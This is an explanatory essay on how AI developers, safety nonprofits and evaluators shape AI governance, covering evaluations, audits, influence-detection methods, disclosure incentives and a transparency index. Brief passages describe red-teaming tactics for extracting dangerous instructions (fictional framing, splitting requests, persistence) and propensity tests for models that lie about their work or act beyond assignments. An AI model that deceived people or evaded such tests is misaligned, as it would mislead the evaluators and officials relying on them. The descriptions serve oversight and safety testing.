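# How AI Developers, Nonprofits and Auditors Shape the Governance of AI

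## The actors and the outcomes they try to change

AI governance is the mix of laws, standards, company policies and working habits that shapes how people build and use artificial intelligence. *Advanced AI Governance*, a survey of research in the field, defines it to include norms and processes as well as laws and institutions. A broad definition makes sense because much of what constrains an AI company in 2026 comes from outside the law, such as policies the company wrote for itself and testing practices that evaluators agreed among themselves.

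A non-state actor here is an organisation or group outside government that tries to affect the governance of AI. The category is broad, and the same survey counts hardware suppliers, universities, standards bodies and the media among the actors that may shape advanced AI. Three groups have an especially direct influence on the rules for the most capable models. Developers train the models. Safety organisations are nonprofits that research, rate or campaign about the risks. Evaluators and auditors examine the developers and their models from outside.

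### Wording, conduct and enforcement

All of these groups write reports, open letters and draft bills, and meet with officials. These activities are distinct from governance outcomes, which are observable results: the text of a law or standard, a company's conduct, or whether anyone enforces the rule. A good law doesn't guarantee that companies will follow it or that regulators will enforce it, though people often conflate these outcomes.

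The first outcome is the wording of a rule. In the autumn of 2026 Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, shared a draft federal bill with members of Congress. According to *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a summary by the law firm Baker Botts, the draft would require the largest developers to test their models for serious risks, publish safety plans and report major incidents to the Department of Commerce. If Congress passed that language, Anthropic would have changed what a rule says, but it might have changed very little about what Anthropic does, since the company already publishes a safety policy.

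Developers can also change their conduct without a new rule. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had started to give a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, access like an employee's. The company cited its own earlier pledge and a voluntary accord rather than a statute. Pledges also need checking against what developers do. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the agreements but argued that they fell short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

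Actors also try to change enforcement, which can become stricter or looser while a law's text stays the same. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that the European Commission has used an existing law to ask OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about recent safety incidents. He also reports an open letter in which three civil-society groups mainly urge EU leaders to use that law, following those questions with its stronger tools, up to fines and removal of a model from the market.

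MIT's *AI Governance Map*, a dataset of governance documents, separately records who proposed each document, whom it targets and who is responsible for enforcing or monitoring it. Governments proposed most of the documents, but some of the ideas in them may have come from others. If a company drafted a bill and a legislator introduced it under her own name, a count of formal proposers would miss the company's role.

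### Who they are and where their money comes from

The best-known developers are OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic, Google and Meta. Researchers call the most advanced systems "frontier" models, which *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best available performance. OpenAI and Anthropic rely on money from investors and from customers who pay to use their models. Google and Meta can also draw on large advertising businesses. All four have a commercial stake in which rules apply to them and when, whatever their staff believe about risk.

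Safety organisations sell no frontier models. The Future of Life Institute campaigns on AI risk and publishes the newsletter that Uuk writes. The Center for AI Safety combines technical research with public advocacy, and the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) does policy research. Donations and philanthropic grants pay for most of this work, so the organisations don't have to please customers, but they do answer to donors, who have their own priorities.

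Evaluators and auditors are a more varied group. Among the nonprofits, METR studies how capable and autonomous models have become, SecureBio tests what models can do in biology, and Transluce researches ways to examine AI systems. Apollo Research is known for testing whether models deceive people. Accenture, which began working as an evaluator inside Anthropic in the autumn of 2026, is a large consulting company that earns fees from its clients.

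An evaluator's legal form is only a limited guide to its independence. METR says it takes no payment from AI companies but does use their products without paying for all the computing power, as NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports, while Accenture has a separate business relationship with Anthropic to promote Anthropic's tools to companies. Anthropic concedes in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation.

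### One model release, examined several ways

The terms used in checking are easier to follow with an example. In this one, a developer is about to release a new model and worries that it could help somebody make a biological weapon.

The imagined company has a safety framework, a published policy stating which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if they appear. *Implementing Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, by the developers' industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, says such policies typically assess risk in two stages. The company's staff first ask whether the model could guide a novice through certain laboratory steps. If it could, they ask whether the safeguards are strong enough to permit a release.

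To answer the first question, the staff run evaluations, which test what a model can do or tends to do. A capability evaluation measures performance on set tasks. For example, the staff might give the model several hundred laboratory troubleshooting problems and compare its score with that of trained biologists. A propensity evaluation measures how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, such as lying about its work or doing things nobody assigned. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) draws this distinction. It is a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of governments that includes the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union.

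A model may score badly because it lacks the skill, because the testers used clumsy prompts, or because it refused to answer questions it could have answered. The Network's guide therefore tells evaluators to work at drawing out a model's abilities before measuring them, a step called elicitation, and warns that weak elicitation can leave real capabilities hidden. This is a problem when a company is in a hurry, because a low score allows it to release the model, and the people who must try hard to raise the score work for that company.

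Red teaming is a deliberate attack on the system to find its weaknesses. Specialists try to get dangerous instructions out of the imagined model by disguising the request as fiction, splitting it into harmless-looking pieces, or persisting over a long conversation. They mainly produce a list of weaknesses for the company to fix. A short list is weak evidence of safety, because the attackers may just have run out of time or ideas.

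To audit a developer is to check its claims or practices against a stated criterion and report a conclusion. Suppose the imagined company promises in its framework to run a full round of biology tests before every release. An auditor would ask for the test logs, compare their dates with the release decision, interview the staff who signed off, and report whether the company kept its promise. The auditor may run some evaluations along the way, but their scores are not in themselves the finding.

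Everything then hangs on the criterion. Brundage and colleagues give the example of a company that claims only to have thought about safety before deploying its system. An auditor could confirm that claim in an afternoon and the public would have learned almost nothing. For this reason they want auditors to apply outside standards and good industry practice too, and not merely to hold companies to their own words. (They also use "evaluation" more broadly, to include examinations of the company as well as the model.)

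Certification adds a formal statement that a product, process or organisation meets a named standard, but it doesn't always add scrutiny. The summary of iTeh Standards' *Artificial Intelligence Conformity Assessment* lists certification alongside testing, inspection, verification and accreditation (the vetting of the bodies that do the checking). The imagined company might hold a certificate for its risk-management process even if the certifier never asked the new model any biology questions, so a customer would be wrong to treat the certificate as an assessment of the model.

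Who does a check is separate from what kind of check it is. In a first-party check, the company's own staff test the model. In a second-party check, a customer tests it with its own needs in mind, as when a hospital group tests a model before buying it. In a third-party check, the examiner is neither the developer nor its customer or contractor for the work under review.

Industry usage is looser. People routinely call an outside firm a "third-party evaluator" even when it works under contract to the developer, and Brundage and colleagues note that evaluators depend on companies' goodwill for access and sometimes for funding. Readers can learn little from the label alone, so it helps to ask who paid for the work and who could withhold the findings.

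The Frontier Model Forum gives developers three reasons to allow outside assessments, which can confirm their safety claims, apply independent methods and supply expertise they lack. Brundage and colleagues add, less comfortably for developers, that a company racing to release a model has a conflict of interest when it judges whether the model is safe enough.

On release day the imagined company publishes a system card, the document that accompanies a model and reports its tests and safeguards. Readers can compare the company's account in the card with what it had said it would do in its safety framework. The comparison is limited, because the cards often give few details about how the testers reached their results, as NPR reports.

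### Why governments lean on outsiders

In any industry, companies know more about their products than regulators do. The gap is unusually wide in AI because the developers have the systems, many of the people who understand them and most of the data a regulator would need. For example, ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that METR found Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year before. METR could find this out because Anthropic had invited it to interview researchers and see internal data, including test scores for unreleased models. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote that outsiders and policymakers struggle to judge the pace because most of the research happens inside the companies. He also acknowledged that Anthropic had redacted a lot of the report.

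Testing public products won't close the gap. Brundage and colleagues point out that a developer may use its most dangerous systems only internally, or offer them only to selected customers, so a tester with an ordinary account can't examine them. Companies also have a legitimate reason to keep some findings private, since a detailed account of how a model could assist an attack might help an attacker.

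California built SB 53, its law on frontier models, around this dependence. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a guide to implementing the law, explains that legislators let companies design their own risk management because the companies hold much of the expertise, and in return required them to disclose evidence that public bodies could check. Researchers from GovAI and Transluce helped write the guide, so outsiders also help shape advice on how the state should carry out its law.

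British and American government institutes have tested models before release and found problems that the developers then fixed. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge this, but think governments will still struggle to hire enough specialists and keep up, so private auditors should do most of the auditing under public supervision. They may well be right, though several of them work for organisations that could expect to do some of it. A legal power to demand information is also of limited use if governments cannot check what companies tell them. The open letter to EU leaders objects that the AI Act's most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations, and asks for the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results.

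### The rules in December 2026

In the United States the binding rules come from the states. Tam, in *United States: Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*, sets out the main ones:

- Under California's SB 53, which has applied since January 2026, large developers must make their safety frameworks public and notify the state of critical incidents.
- New York's RAISE Act will start to apply in January 2027.
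- Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028.
- Connecticut has a narrower law on internal risk reporting and protection for whistleblowers.

In Europe, the AI Act binds developers of the most capable models, who can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice.

At the federal level in the United States, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a voluntary pledge by leading companies, and Anthropic's bill is a private draft, one of several competing proposals. The FRONTIER Act is still a bill. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that one of its two authors was reworking it and might go ahead without the other. California published recommendations for further safety legislation on 18 November (Varona, 2026, *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*). Democrats will control both houses of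 Congress from January under a Republican president, and *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Crowell & Moring, treats the scope and timing of any federal law as uncertain.

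## How non-state influence is classified and detected

If Congress passes a federal AI law, several organisations will claim some credit for it. Anthropic has already shared a draft, and other companies and nonprofits lobby for the provisions they want. To work out which of them influenced the law, an observer needs to classify what each group did and then test whether it changed anything.

*Shapers, brokers and doers* (Nasiritousi, 2016), a Linköping University thesis on climate change, offers a useful way to sort the work of non-state groups. It studied environmental organisations, business associations, indigenous peoples' groups and others, and identified three roles. Shapers supply information and ideas. Brokers carry knowledge, norms and initiatives from one organisation to another. Doers implement policies and influence behaviour. Groups differ in how much they take on each role, and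 the thesis adds that the roles keep changing, partly because the groups themselves push for recognition and a larger place in policymaking.

The three roles transfer well to AI because they describe kinds of work that somebody has to do in any field, although outsiders in AI depend more heavily on the companies for evidence.

### Shaping information

In this role, an actor takes knowledge that policymakers lack, such as test results or a record of incidents, and turns it into something an official can use. For example, an evaluator might spend a month measuring whether a model can guide a novice through laboratory work, then condense the results into a two-page brief for a legislator's staff. The brief is the immediate output, but it has influence only if it changes a decision.

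The political scientist Peter Haas explained in 1992 why officials listen to experts. When a problem is new and technical, a government may not know what its interests require, so it turns to people who seem to understand the problem. Haas called such people an epistemic community, meaning a network of professionals with recognised expertise who share values, beliefs about cause and effect, standards for judging evidence, and a policy goal. Their agreement matters because governments that consult different members will hear much the same advice. In Haas's best-known case, ecologists and marine scientists around the Mediterranean advised governments, and some took posts inside them. They helped bring countries otherwise on poor terms into a common plan against pollution.

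AI experts only partly fit this description. Many use the same tests and read the same papers, but they disagree sharply about how dangerous advanced systems are and what would make them safer. They may be better described as several rival communities, which weakens the mechanism because a legislator can choose the expert whose advice she already likes.

In *Activists Beyond Borders* (1998), Margaret Keck and Kathryn Sikkink describe how campaigners practice "information politics", which means gathering credible facts quickly and getting them to people who can act on them. Unlike Haas's experts, who gain influence because uncertain officials consult them, campaigners choose an audience and approach it. If their own government won't listen, they may take the evidence to allies abroad, who then press that government. Keck and Sikkink call this the boomerang pattern. An AI nonprofit that fails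 to persuade officials in Washington could try something similar in Brussels, because the same companies sell their models in Europe.

The most common problem with information given to officials is that it is selective. Whoever holds the evidence can release only the favourable part, and an official with no other source will struggle to notice what is missing. Sound and complete evidence can also arrive too late to inform the decision.

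### Brokering norms

A norm is a shared expectation about how a type of organisation should behave. A broker starts with a practice that one or two organisations already follow, or with a proposed one. It then takes the idea to other organisations, learns their objections, and helps them agree on a version. The result is a shared habit or a common text, such as a code, standard or pledge.

*The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Tallberg, Erman and colleagues, 2023) mentions the Partnership on AI, an organisation with more than 50 members, including leading American technology companies, that supports research on the ethics and governance of AI. Like the Partnership, METR has been a broker. It outlined the approach behind Anthropic's first safety framework in 2023, and other developers later published comparable policies.

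In *Brokerage, Intermediation, Translation*, Hönke and Müller (2018) argue that governing through brokers, or go-betweens, is also widespread in Europe and North America, though scholars have often treated brokers as a relic or as a defect of politics outside the West. They add that reforms in recent decades have turned nongovernmental organisations, experts and companies into brokers. Brokers are rarely neutral, because whoever writes the compromise draft decides which disagreements to settle and which to obscure.

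Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink's three-stage "life cycle" of norms, set out in 1998 with countries in mind, can also describe how a practice spreads from a few enthusiasts to a whole industry. In the first stage, norm entrepreneurs, people who campaign for a new standard of behaviour, persuade some early adopters. Once enough have joined to reach a tipping point, a "cascade" begins, in which the rest adopt the norm largely because they want to look respectable. In the last stage, people internalise the norm, writing it into laws and professional training and eventually no longer arguing about it.

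Finnemore and Sikkink suggested that the tipping point rarely comes before about a third of countries have adopted a norm, and that some countries matter more than others. That threshold is of little use for frontier AI, where a third of the leading developers might be two companies. Their point about motives is more helpful, because a company that publishes a safety framework to match its rivals may copy the headings and leave out the commitments. To find out whether the company has internalized the norm, one could ask whether its staff would still run the tests if nobody outside would read the results.

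Brokering therefore tends to fail by producing vague agreements, since it is easiest to get everyone to sign when no one has to change anything. Tallberg and colleagues cite research on "ethics washing", in which companies commit to non-binding guidelines while getting around regulation.

### Implementing measures

Implementation begins with an existing rule or promise. Someone must decide what it means in a particular case, do the required work and check the result. In the imagined model release, the staff who run the biology tests and the auditor who checks their logs are both implementing. Implementation produces a change in conduct or a finding on whether the company complied.

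In 2017, Kenneth Abbott, David Levi-Faur and Duncan Snidal described the checker's position using the regulator-intermediary-target model. In the simplest kind of regulation, a regulator makes a rule and a target obeys it. Often, though, the regulator lacks something it needs, such as expertise, staff or access, and an intermediary supplies it. The intermediary may explain the rule to the target, monitor the target and report back to the regulator. If a state requires an AI developer to hire an auditor, the state is the regulator, the developer is the target and the auditor is the intermediary.

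The model also covers private rules. When METR checks Anthropic's conduct against Anthropic's own safety framework, the company is both regulator and target, because it wrote the rules and must follow them. It also controls much of what METR, the intermediary, gets to see. The check can still be useful, but METR has no separate regulator to turn to if Anthropic becomes uncooperative.

In *Rethinking Private Authority* (2014), Jessica Green distinguishes two kinds of private authority by their source. Under delegated authority, governments hand over a task and can take it back. Her examples include the private firms that verified emissions-cutting projects under a United Nations scheme. Under entrepreneurial authority, private actors write a rule on their own initiative and persuade others to follow it. Two nongovernmental organisations did this with the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, which companies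 around the world use to count their emissions.

AI governance involves both delegated and entrepreneurial authority. Illinois will delegate authority to auditors when its audit requirement starts in 2028, and "regulatory markets", in which companies would have to hire a government-licensed private regulator, would delegate much more. METR's position inside Anthropic is closer to entrepreneurial authority, since it depends on the company's consent. Either kind of authority can be effective without being democratic. Erman and Furendal argue in *The Democratization of Global AI Governance and the Role of Tech Companies* that technology companies currently lack the kind of authority needed to make AI governance more democratic.

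When an audit fails, the auditor has usually issued a certificate after a superficial check, and the company carries on as before. This may happen because the auditor saw only the records the company chose to show, or because the auditor wanted to be hired again.

Each of the three groups does some of all three kinds of work:

| | Shaping information | Brokering norms | Implementing measures |
|---|---|---|---|
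| **Developers** | Anthropic gives METR internal data on its pace of development | The Frontier Model Forum describes a common two-stage method for assessing risk | A company runs the biology tests that its safety framework promises |
| **Safety organisations** | The Future of Life Institute publishes a newsletter on the EU AI Act | The Partnership on AI brings companies and other groups together on AI ethics | GovAI researchers help write a guide to implementing California's SB 53 |
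| **Evaluators and auditors** | METR reports that Anthropic's development has roughly doubled in speed in a year | METR outlines the approach behind Anthropic's first safety framework | Accenture works as an evaluator inside Anthropic |

The categories overlap in practice. METR's work inside Anthropic carries out a pledge and produces information, and it may become a norm if other developers copy the arrangement. It is therefore safer to classify activities than organisations, because the label "evaluator" leaves out much of what METR does.

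### Power that the three roles miss

Some influence doesn't depend on supplying a fact, spreading a practice or carrying out a rule. A company can donate to a candidate, or get a concession without asking because legislators fear losing its investment. In *Business Power in Global Governance* (2007), Doris Fuchs described such advantages more fully, separating instrumental, structural and discursive power.

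Instrumental power is the direct use of resources to sway decision-makers, as in lobbying and campaign finance. Some lobbying also fits under shaping information, because lobbyists may bring useful information. Campaign donations do not fit there, so direct political pressure needs its own category. For example, a legislator might change her vote because she expects an industry-funded opponent at the next election, without having learned anything new about AI.

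Structural power comes from a company's position in the economy. If a state's leaders worry that strict audits would lead a large developer to build its next data centre elsewhere, they may soften the bill before the company says anything. Fuchs also counted the power that businesses gain when they set rules themselves. California's SB 53 seems to give developers a related advantage by letting them design their own risk management. The legislators had their own reasons for this, but they had fewer options because the companies held the relevant knowledge.

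Fuchs's discursive power is the ability to shape how people understand a problem. It overlaps with shaping information, but it also affects which questions people consider in the first place. A company may publish accurate test results and still benefit if everyone thinks of AI safety as a matter of testing models, because that view leaves out whether the company should have built the model at all. Safety organisations also have discursive power. When they persuade officials to treat AI as a possible cause of catastrophe, other worries, such as discrimination or lost jobs, may get less attention.

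Fuchs wrote about business, and nonprofits lag furthest behind business in structural power because few governments worry that a think tank will move its headquarters. Evaluators could gain structural power, however. If a law required every frontier developer to pass an audit and only three firms could do the work, a regulator would hesitate to disqualify one of them.

The choice of forum can matter as much as the arguments made there. Tallberg and colleagues describe global AI governance as a "regime complex", a set of partly overlapping rules and institutions with no central authority. Research on other regime complexes has found "venue shopping", in which actors take an issue to whichever body is most likely to favour them. A developer that moved a dispute from a legislature to a technical standards committee might win before anyone had discussed the substance.

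### Classifications made for AI

Other schemes divide the field differently because they address different questions. *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit* (Cibralic, Predd and Girven, 2026), a study for the American research organisation RAND, examines how business and civil society could reduce the risks of very advanced AI where governments move too slowly. It identifies three roles, based on a literature review, interviews and five tabletop exercises, in which participants act out a scenario.

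One role is managing technical and operational risks, which is mostly implementation. Cibralic and colleagues suggest that large developers keep separate risk teams and write safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use), while smaller companies start by naming a responsible executive and listing where they use AI.

Another is to shape incentives. A big customer could refuse to buy from a developer that skips certain tests, and an insurer could ask for evidence of those tests before it covers the company. The climate typology has no obvious category for this kind of pressure. The customer may help to spread a norm, but it influences the developer by threatening to take its money elsewhere, which is closer to Fuchs's structural power.

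The remaining role is to support social stability and public trust, for example by retraining workers or giving people reliable information about AI. This covers much more than the text, conduct and enforcement of rules for developers. A union that helps its members find new work does something valuable, but it may not change how anyone governs AI. The RAND roles are also mainly advice about what outside groups could usefully do, so they are weak evidence of what those groups have achieved.

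IAPP's *Mapping and understanding the AI governance ecosystem* (2025) sorts actors by type and lists each type's functions. This is useful as a directory, but the boundaries between types are unclear. The entry for research institutes includes those inside universities and large technology companies. The two might publish very similar papers, but only the company laboratory belongs to a business that the resulting rules would bind.

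A more detailed map could follow a rule from early research and policy recommendations through lobbying, lawmaking, technical standards and company compliance to, eventually, verification. Some rules bypass the legislature, as when developers agree on a standard among themselves or employees push their own company to change a policy. This detail helps to locate failures. A recommendation might become law, for instance, but lose most of its effect when a standards committee decides what compliance means. However, a long list of activities makes it harder to see that many of them work in the same way.

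Tallberg and colleagues offer four questions where the other schemes offer categories: what non-state actors want, whether they can get into the places where people make the rules, whether they take part once they can, and whether they influence the resulting rules. The order is useful because a group can pass one stage and fail at the next. A small nonprofit may have the right to attend a meeting but no money to send anyone. Even attendance shows little by itself. Tallberg and colleagues note an argument that such groups take part in international processes largely to sustain or expand their own resources.

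They also judged in 2023 that research on global AI governance had mostly described arrangements and largely failed to explain them. Their fourth question is the hardest and can't be answered with a classification.

### How to show influence

An actor influenced a result if the result would have been different without the actor's involvement. Researchers cannot observe that alternative, so they look for indirect evidence, using three main methods.

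**Preference attainment** measures how close the result is to what an actor asked for. A researcher records each group's request, records the outcome, and compares them. If the issue has a natural scale, such as a number of days, the score can be

attainment = 1 − |x − a| / r

where *x* is the outcome, *a* is what the actor asked for, and *r* is the distance between the two most extreme requests. A score of 1 means that the actor got exactly what it wanted, and 0 means that the outcome was as far away as the other side's request. The method works for hundreds of issues at once and doesn't require access to private meetings. However, it takes public requests at face value, and a shrewd lobbyist may ask for twice what the client needs. It also can't separate causing a result from liking it.

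The quantity that a researcher really wants is

influence = |n − a| − |x − a|

where *n* is the outcome that would have occurred without the actor. A positive number means that the actor pulled the result towards its request, and a negative number means that its effort backfired. Everything difficult is in *n*.

**Comparison of successive texts** can expose a hidden drafter whom a count of formal proposers would miss. A researcher compares the drafts of a law with the letters and model bills sent to the legislators writing it, and looks for where a phrase or requirement first appears. But two documents can match because both copied a third, and a legislator can take an idea while changing every word. The method is also poor at detecting deletions made to please somebody who never put the request in writing.

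**Process tracing** examines how a particular decision was made. The researcher sets out the steps by which the actor could have caused the outcome, works out what evidence each step should have left, and does the same for rival explanations. Memos, emails, calendars and interviews then help the researcher decide between them. The political scientist Stephen Van Evera named the main kinds of test. A "hoop test" is one an explanation must pass to remain possible. For example, a letter can't have caused a decision made before it was written. A "smoking gun", such as an emailed instruction to paste a company's paragraph into the draft, strongly supports an explanation, though its absence proves little. Process tracing gives the best evidence about cause, but it's slow, covers few cases and depends on records that companies and governments may not release.

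Researchers can also ask insiders which groups had influence. *Shapers, Brokers and Doers* used survey data and qualitative methods to study both the activities that groups are perceived to perform and those they may actually perform. Perceptions matter because officials act on them, but a well-known organisation may get credit for a less visible one's work.

A hypothetical case shows how much the methods can differ. The first draft of a state bill would require AI developers to report serious incidents within 30 days. A nonprofit writes to the legislative committee to ask for 10 days, while a trade association wants to keep 30. The committee changes the deadline to 10 days, and the nonprofit tells its donors that it has won.

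The nonprofit scores 1 on preference attainment and the association scores 0. The amended clause also shares an unusual phrase with the nonprofit's letter, about when the reporting period begins, which seems to confirm the nonprofit's influence. Then a researcher obtains the committee's files and finds a staff memo dated 3 March, two weeks before the nonprofit's letter arrived on 17 March. The memo had already recommended 10 days, so that companies could report AI incidents on the same timetable as data breaches. Both the memo and the letter had taken the phrase from the state's existing law on data breaches.

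The nonprofit's explanation fails the hoop test unless the nonprofit had also spoken to the staff before 3 March, which the researcher should check. If it hadn't spoken to them by then, the deadline would have been 10 days anyway, so *n* equals *x* and the nonprofit's influence is zero. In that case, the nonprofit got everything it asked for without causing any of it, which the philosopher Brian Barry called luck, to distinguish it from power.

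Preference attainment can also miss real influence, because a group that loses in public may have prevented something it would have liked much less. Suppose the memo had recommended 5 days, and the staff had moved to 10 after the association showed them that companies couldn't finish an investigation any sooner. The association would still score 0 because it had asked for 30, even though it had moved the deadline 5 days in its own direction.

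Deadlines are easy to measure, but conduct and enforcement usually aren't, so detecting influence on them depends largely on the order of events. The open letter to EU leaders urged them to follow up the Commission's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic, so it can't have prompted those questions. If the Commission later fines one of the companies, the letter will have come before the fine, but so will the safety incidents, which might have led to a fine without the letter. Similarly, Anthropic cited its own pledge and a voluntary accord when it gave METR access like an employee's. Dated internal records could show whether the accord changed the company's plans or matched what it had already decided to do.

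## What AI developers disclose and withhold

Anthropic holds those internal records, and outsiders will usually see them only if it agrees. Economists call this an information asymmetry. It gives a developer influence even without lobbyists, because the developer chooses what to measure, which results to publish, when to publish them and who hears first. An official deciding whether a model needs stricter rules has to work with the information those choices make available.

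### From a test to an official's desk

Suppose the company imagined earlier, which worries about biological weapons, gives its new model 300 laboratory troubleshooting problems. The model solves 180 (60%), while trained biologists solve 50%. This result is alarming, and there are several points at which the company could leave it out of what it discloses.

If the staff had tested the model's textbook knowledge instead of its practical skills, or had made little effort to draw out its abilities, nobody would have learned that it could outdo biologists at practical work.

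Next, the staff choose which version of the model to report on. The 60% came from a version without safeguards. The public version refuses many of the questions and solves only 20%. Both figures are accurate, but if the system card gives only the second, readers may mistake the refusals for a lack of knowledge, which would be much more reassuring than refusals.

Managers and lawyers then edit the draft. They might replace the figure with a phrase such as "some uplift" or, if the release date is close, hold it back for a later card published after the legislature has voted.

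A legislator's aide who has only an afternoon to read the card will probably rely on the company's own summary, and the memo that reaches the legislator may say only that the company found no serious biology risk. Detail can be lost this way without anyone lying. The company could instead brief the legislator in private, which might give her more detail but would leave outside experts with nothing to check.

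The example has to be imaginary, because someone who has read only a real system card can't tell what its writers left out.

### Information as help, and as a burden

Developers also use information to help politicians who already agree with them. *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (Hall and Deardorff, 2006) tries to explain why lobbyists in the US Congress spend most of their effort on their allies. If lobbying were mainly a trade of donations for votes, or an attempt to persuade, undecided legislators would be better targets. The trading theory has other problems. One study the paper discusses implied that farm groups had bought votes on a 1985 bill with less than $200 each in extra donations, and think tanks with no donations to offer still get plenty of access.

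They argue that lobbyists do some of the work of allied legislators. Legislators care about several issues but have too few staff to pursue them all, and they achieve little on any issue without spending time on it. Lobbyists make one issue easier to work on by supplying policy analysis, political intelligence and labour.

Suppose a legislator has 100 staff hours a month and wants to write a housing bill and an AI bill, each of which takes 80 hours. She cares more about housing, so the AI bill gets the remaining 20 hours and isn't finished. A developer that likes her approach then offers draft text and technical briefings that save her staff 60 hours. She can now write both bills, though her opinions haven't changed. Hall and Deardorff compare this help to a matching grant because it helps only legislators who put in effort of their own.

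Anthropic's draft federal bill would be a subsidy of this kind to any member of Congress who wanted a similar law. Because it would help members who already want such a law, a researcher who looked for changed votes would miss its effect. The help may be accurate and still tilt the outcome, because a legislator who wants a stricter law than the company does will have to find technical help elsewhere. Safety organisations can supply some of that help, but not a developer's internal results.

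Hall and Deardorff accept that lobbyists sometimes try to change minds. Their theory also explains less about regulators, who may already have plenty of information. Wagner (2010), in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*, describes how a company or other participant can gain control of a regulation by submitting so much information that others can't keep up. American agencies must consider all the comments they receive on a proposed rule, so a well-funded company can send technical reports, follow-up memos and petitions until the agency's staff run short of time. Smaller groups drop out because they can't pay experts to read it all, and the agency hears mostly from those who remain.

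Wagner argues that this can happen even when officials are determined to resist it, and even when nobody intends it. She blames the law for failing to make participants filter what they submit. Her main examples are American pollution rules, and Congress has no comparable duty to read what people send it, so the danger for AI will be greatest where agencies write detailed technical rules. Still, her argument is a good reason not to expect more disclosure to solve every problem, since the imagined company could hide its 60% in 2,000 pages of test logs about as well as by leaving it out.

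### When silence gives a developer away

A developer's silence might suggest that it has something to hide. In separate 1981 papers, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom explained when silence should have this effect.

Suppose each developer's model has a risk level from 1 (safest) to 5, all equally likely, and every developer wants to look safe. Everyone knows that all the developers have tested their models. A developer can publish its result or withhold it, but can't fake it.

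If developers at risk levels 1 to 5 all stayed silent, outsiders would assume each had the average risk, which is 3. Developers at levels 1 and 2 would do better by publishing, so they publish. The remaining developers average 4, so those at level 3 publish as well. That leaves levels 4 and 5, with an average of 4.5, and developers at level 4 publish to avoid being judged riskier than they are. Only developers at level 5 stay silent, so outsiders can infer their risk level from their silence.

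In 1985 Ronald Dye showed how this breaks down if outsiders don't know who has any information to disclose. Take 100 developers and let each have an even chance of having tested its model. On average, 50 have no result and 50 have one, with 10 at each level. Suppose that levels 4 and 5 hide. The silent group then contains 50 untested developers, whose average risk is 3, and 20 that are hiding, whose average is 4.5:

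average risk of the silent group = (50 × 3 + 20 × 4.5) / 70 ≈ 3.43

Developers at risk level 3 still publish their results, because 3 looks better than 3.43, the average level outsiders assume for developers that stay silent. Developers at levels 4 and 5 look safer if they stay silent, so they have no reason to publish. Some of the harm falls on honest developers that haven't tested, since outsiders now think they are riskier than they are.

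With these numbers, developers whose models are at level 4 start to publish only if more than five in six developers have tested. A duty to test, and to say so, therefore matters as much as a duty to publish. If every developer had to state whether it had run the test, readers could tell the 20 that were hiding results from the 50 that had none. Developers with a 4 would then publish to avoid being taken for a 5, leaving only the 5s silent. Without a duty to test, a duty to publish existing results could even backfire, because a developer that suspected its model was a 4 or a 5 might decide not to test it.

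Unlike the results in the model, real test results don't reduce to one number, so a company can publish the good ones and omit the bad ones without falling silent. The model also assumes that publishing costs nothing and that outsiders always draw the sceptical conclusion from silence. Some companies seem willing to risk that conclusion. Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer the Future of Life Institute's 2026 safety survey, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*.

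### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The best long-running measure of what developers publish is an index that researchers at Stanford, Princeton and other universities have produced since 2023. It covers foundation models, the general-purpose systems on which other products are built. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, with one point for each adequate disclosure. The indicators cover the data, computing power and other resources that go into a model, the model itself, and how people use it.

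Seven companies prepared their own reports, and the researchers compiled the other six from public sources. Two researchers scored each indicator separately, agreeing 89% of the time, and settled their disagreements by discussion. The companies could then object or disclose more, which raised their scores by almost 10 points on average.

| Edition | Companies scored | Average score | Highest score |
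|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 |

The 2025 edition seems to be the latest, and Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) reported it as current in October 2026.

The average score fell from 58 to 41, but the two editions measured different things. Only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same, and the researchers made several of the others stricter. They also added four companies that scored between 14 and 32. Without those four, the average would have been about 49, so they account for roughly half of the drop.

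Some of the decline is probably real. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI Is on the Decline* reports that Meta's score fell from 60 to 31 and Mistral's from 55 to 18. Those drops seem too large to attribute to stricter scoring alone, since IBM and Writer both rose under the same rules. AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power and energy used for its model in 2024 but not in 2025. Companies also became less willing to take part. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's own summary, states that 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% a year earlier.

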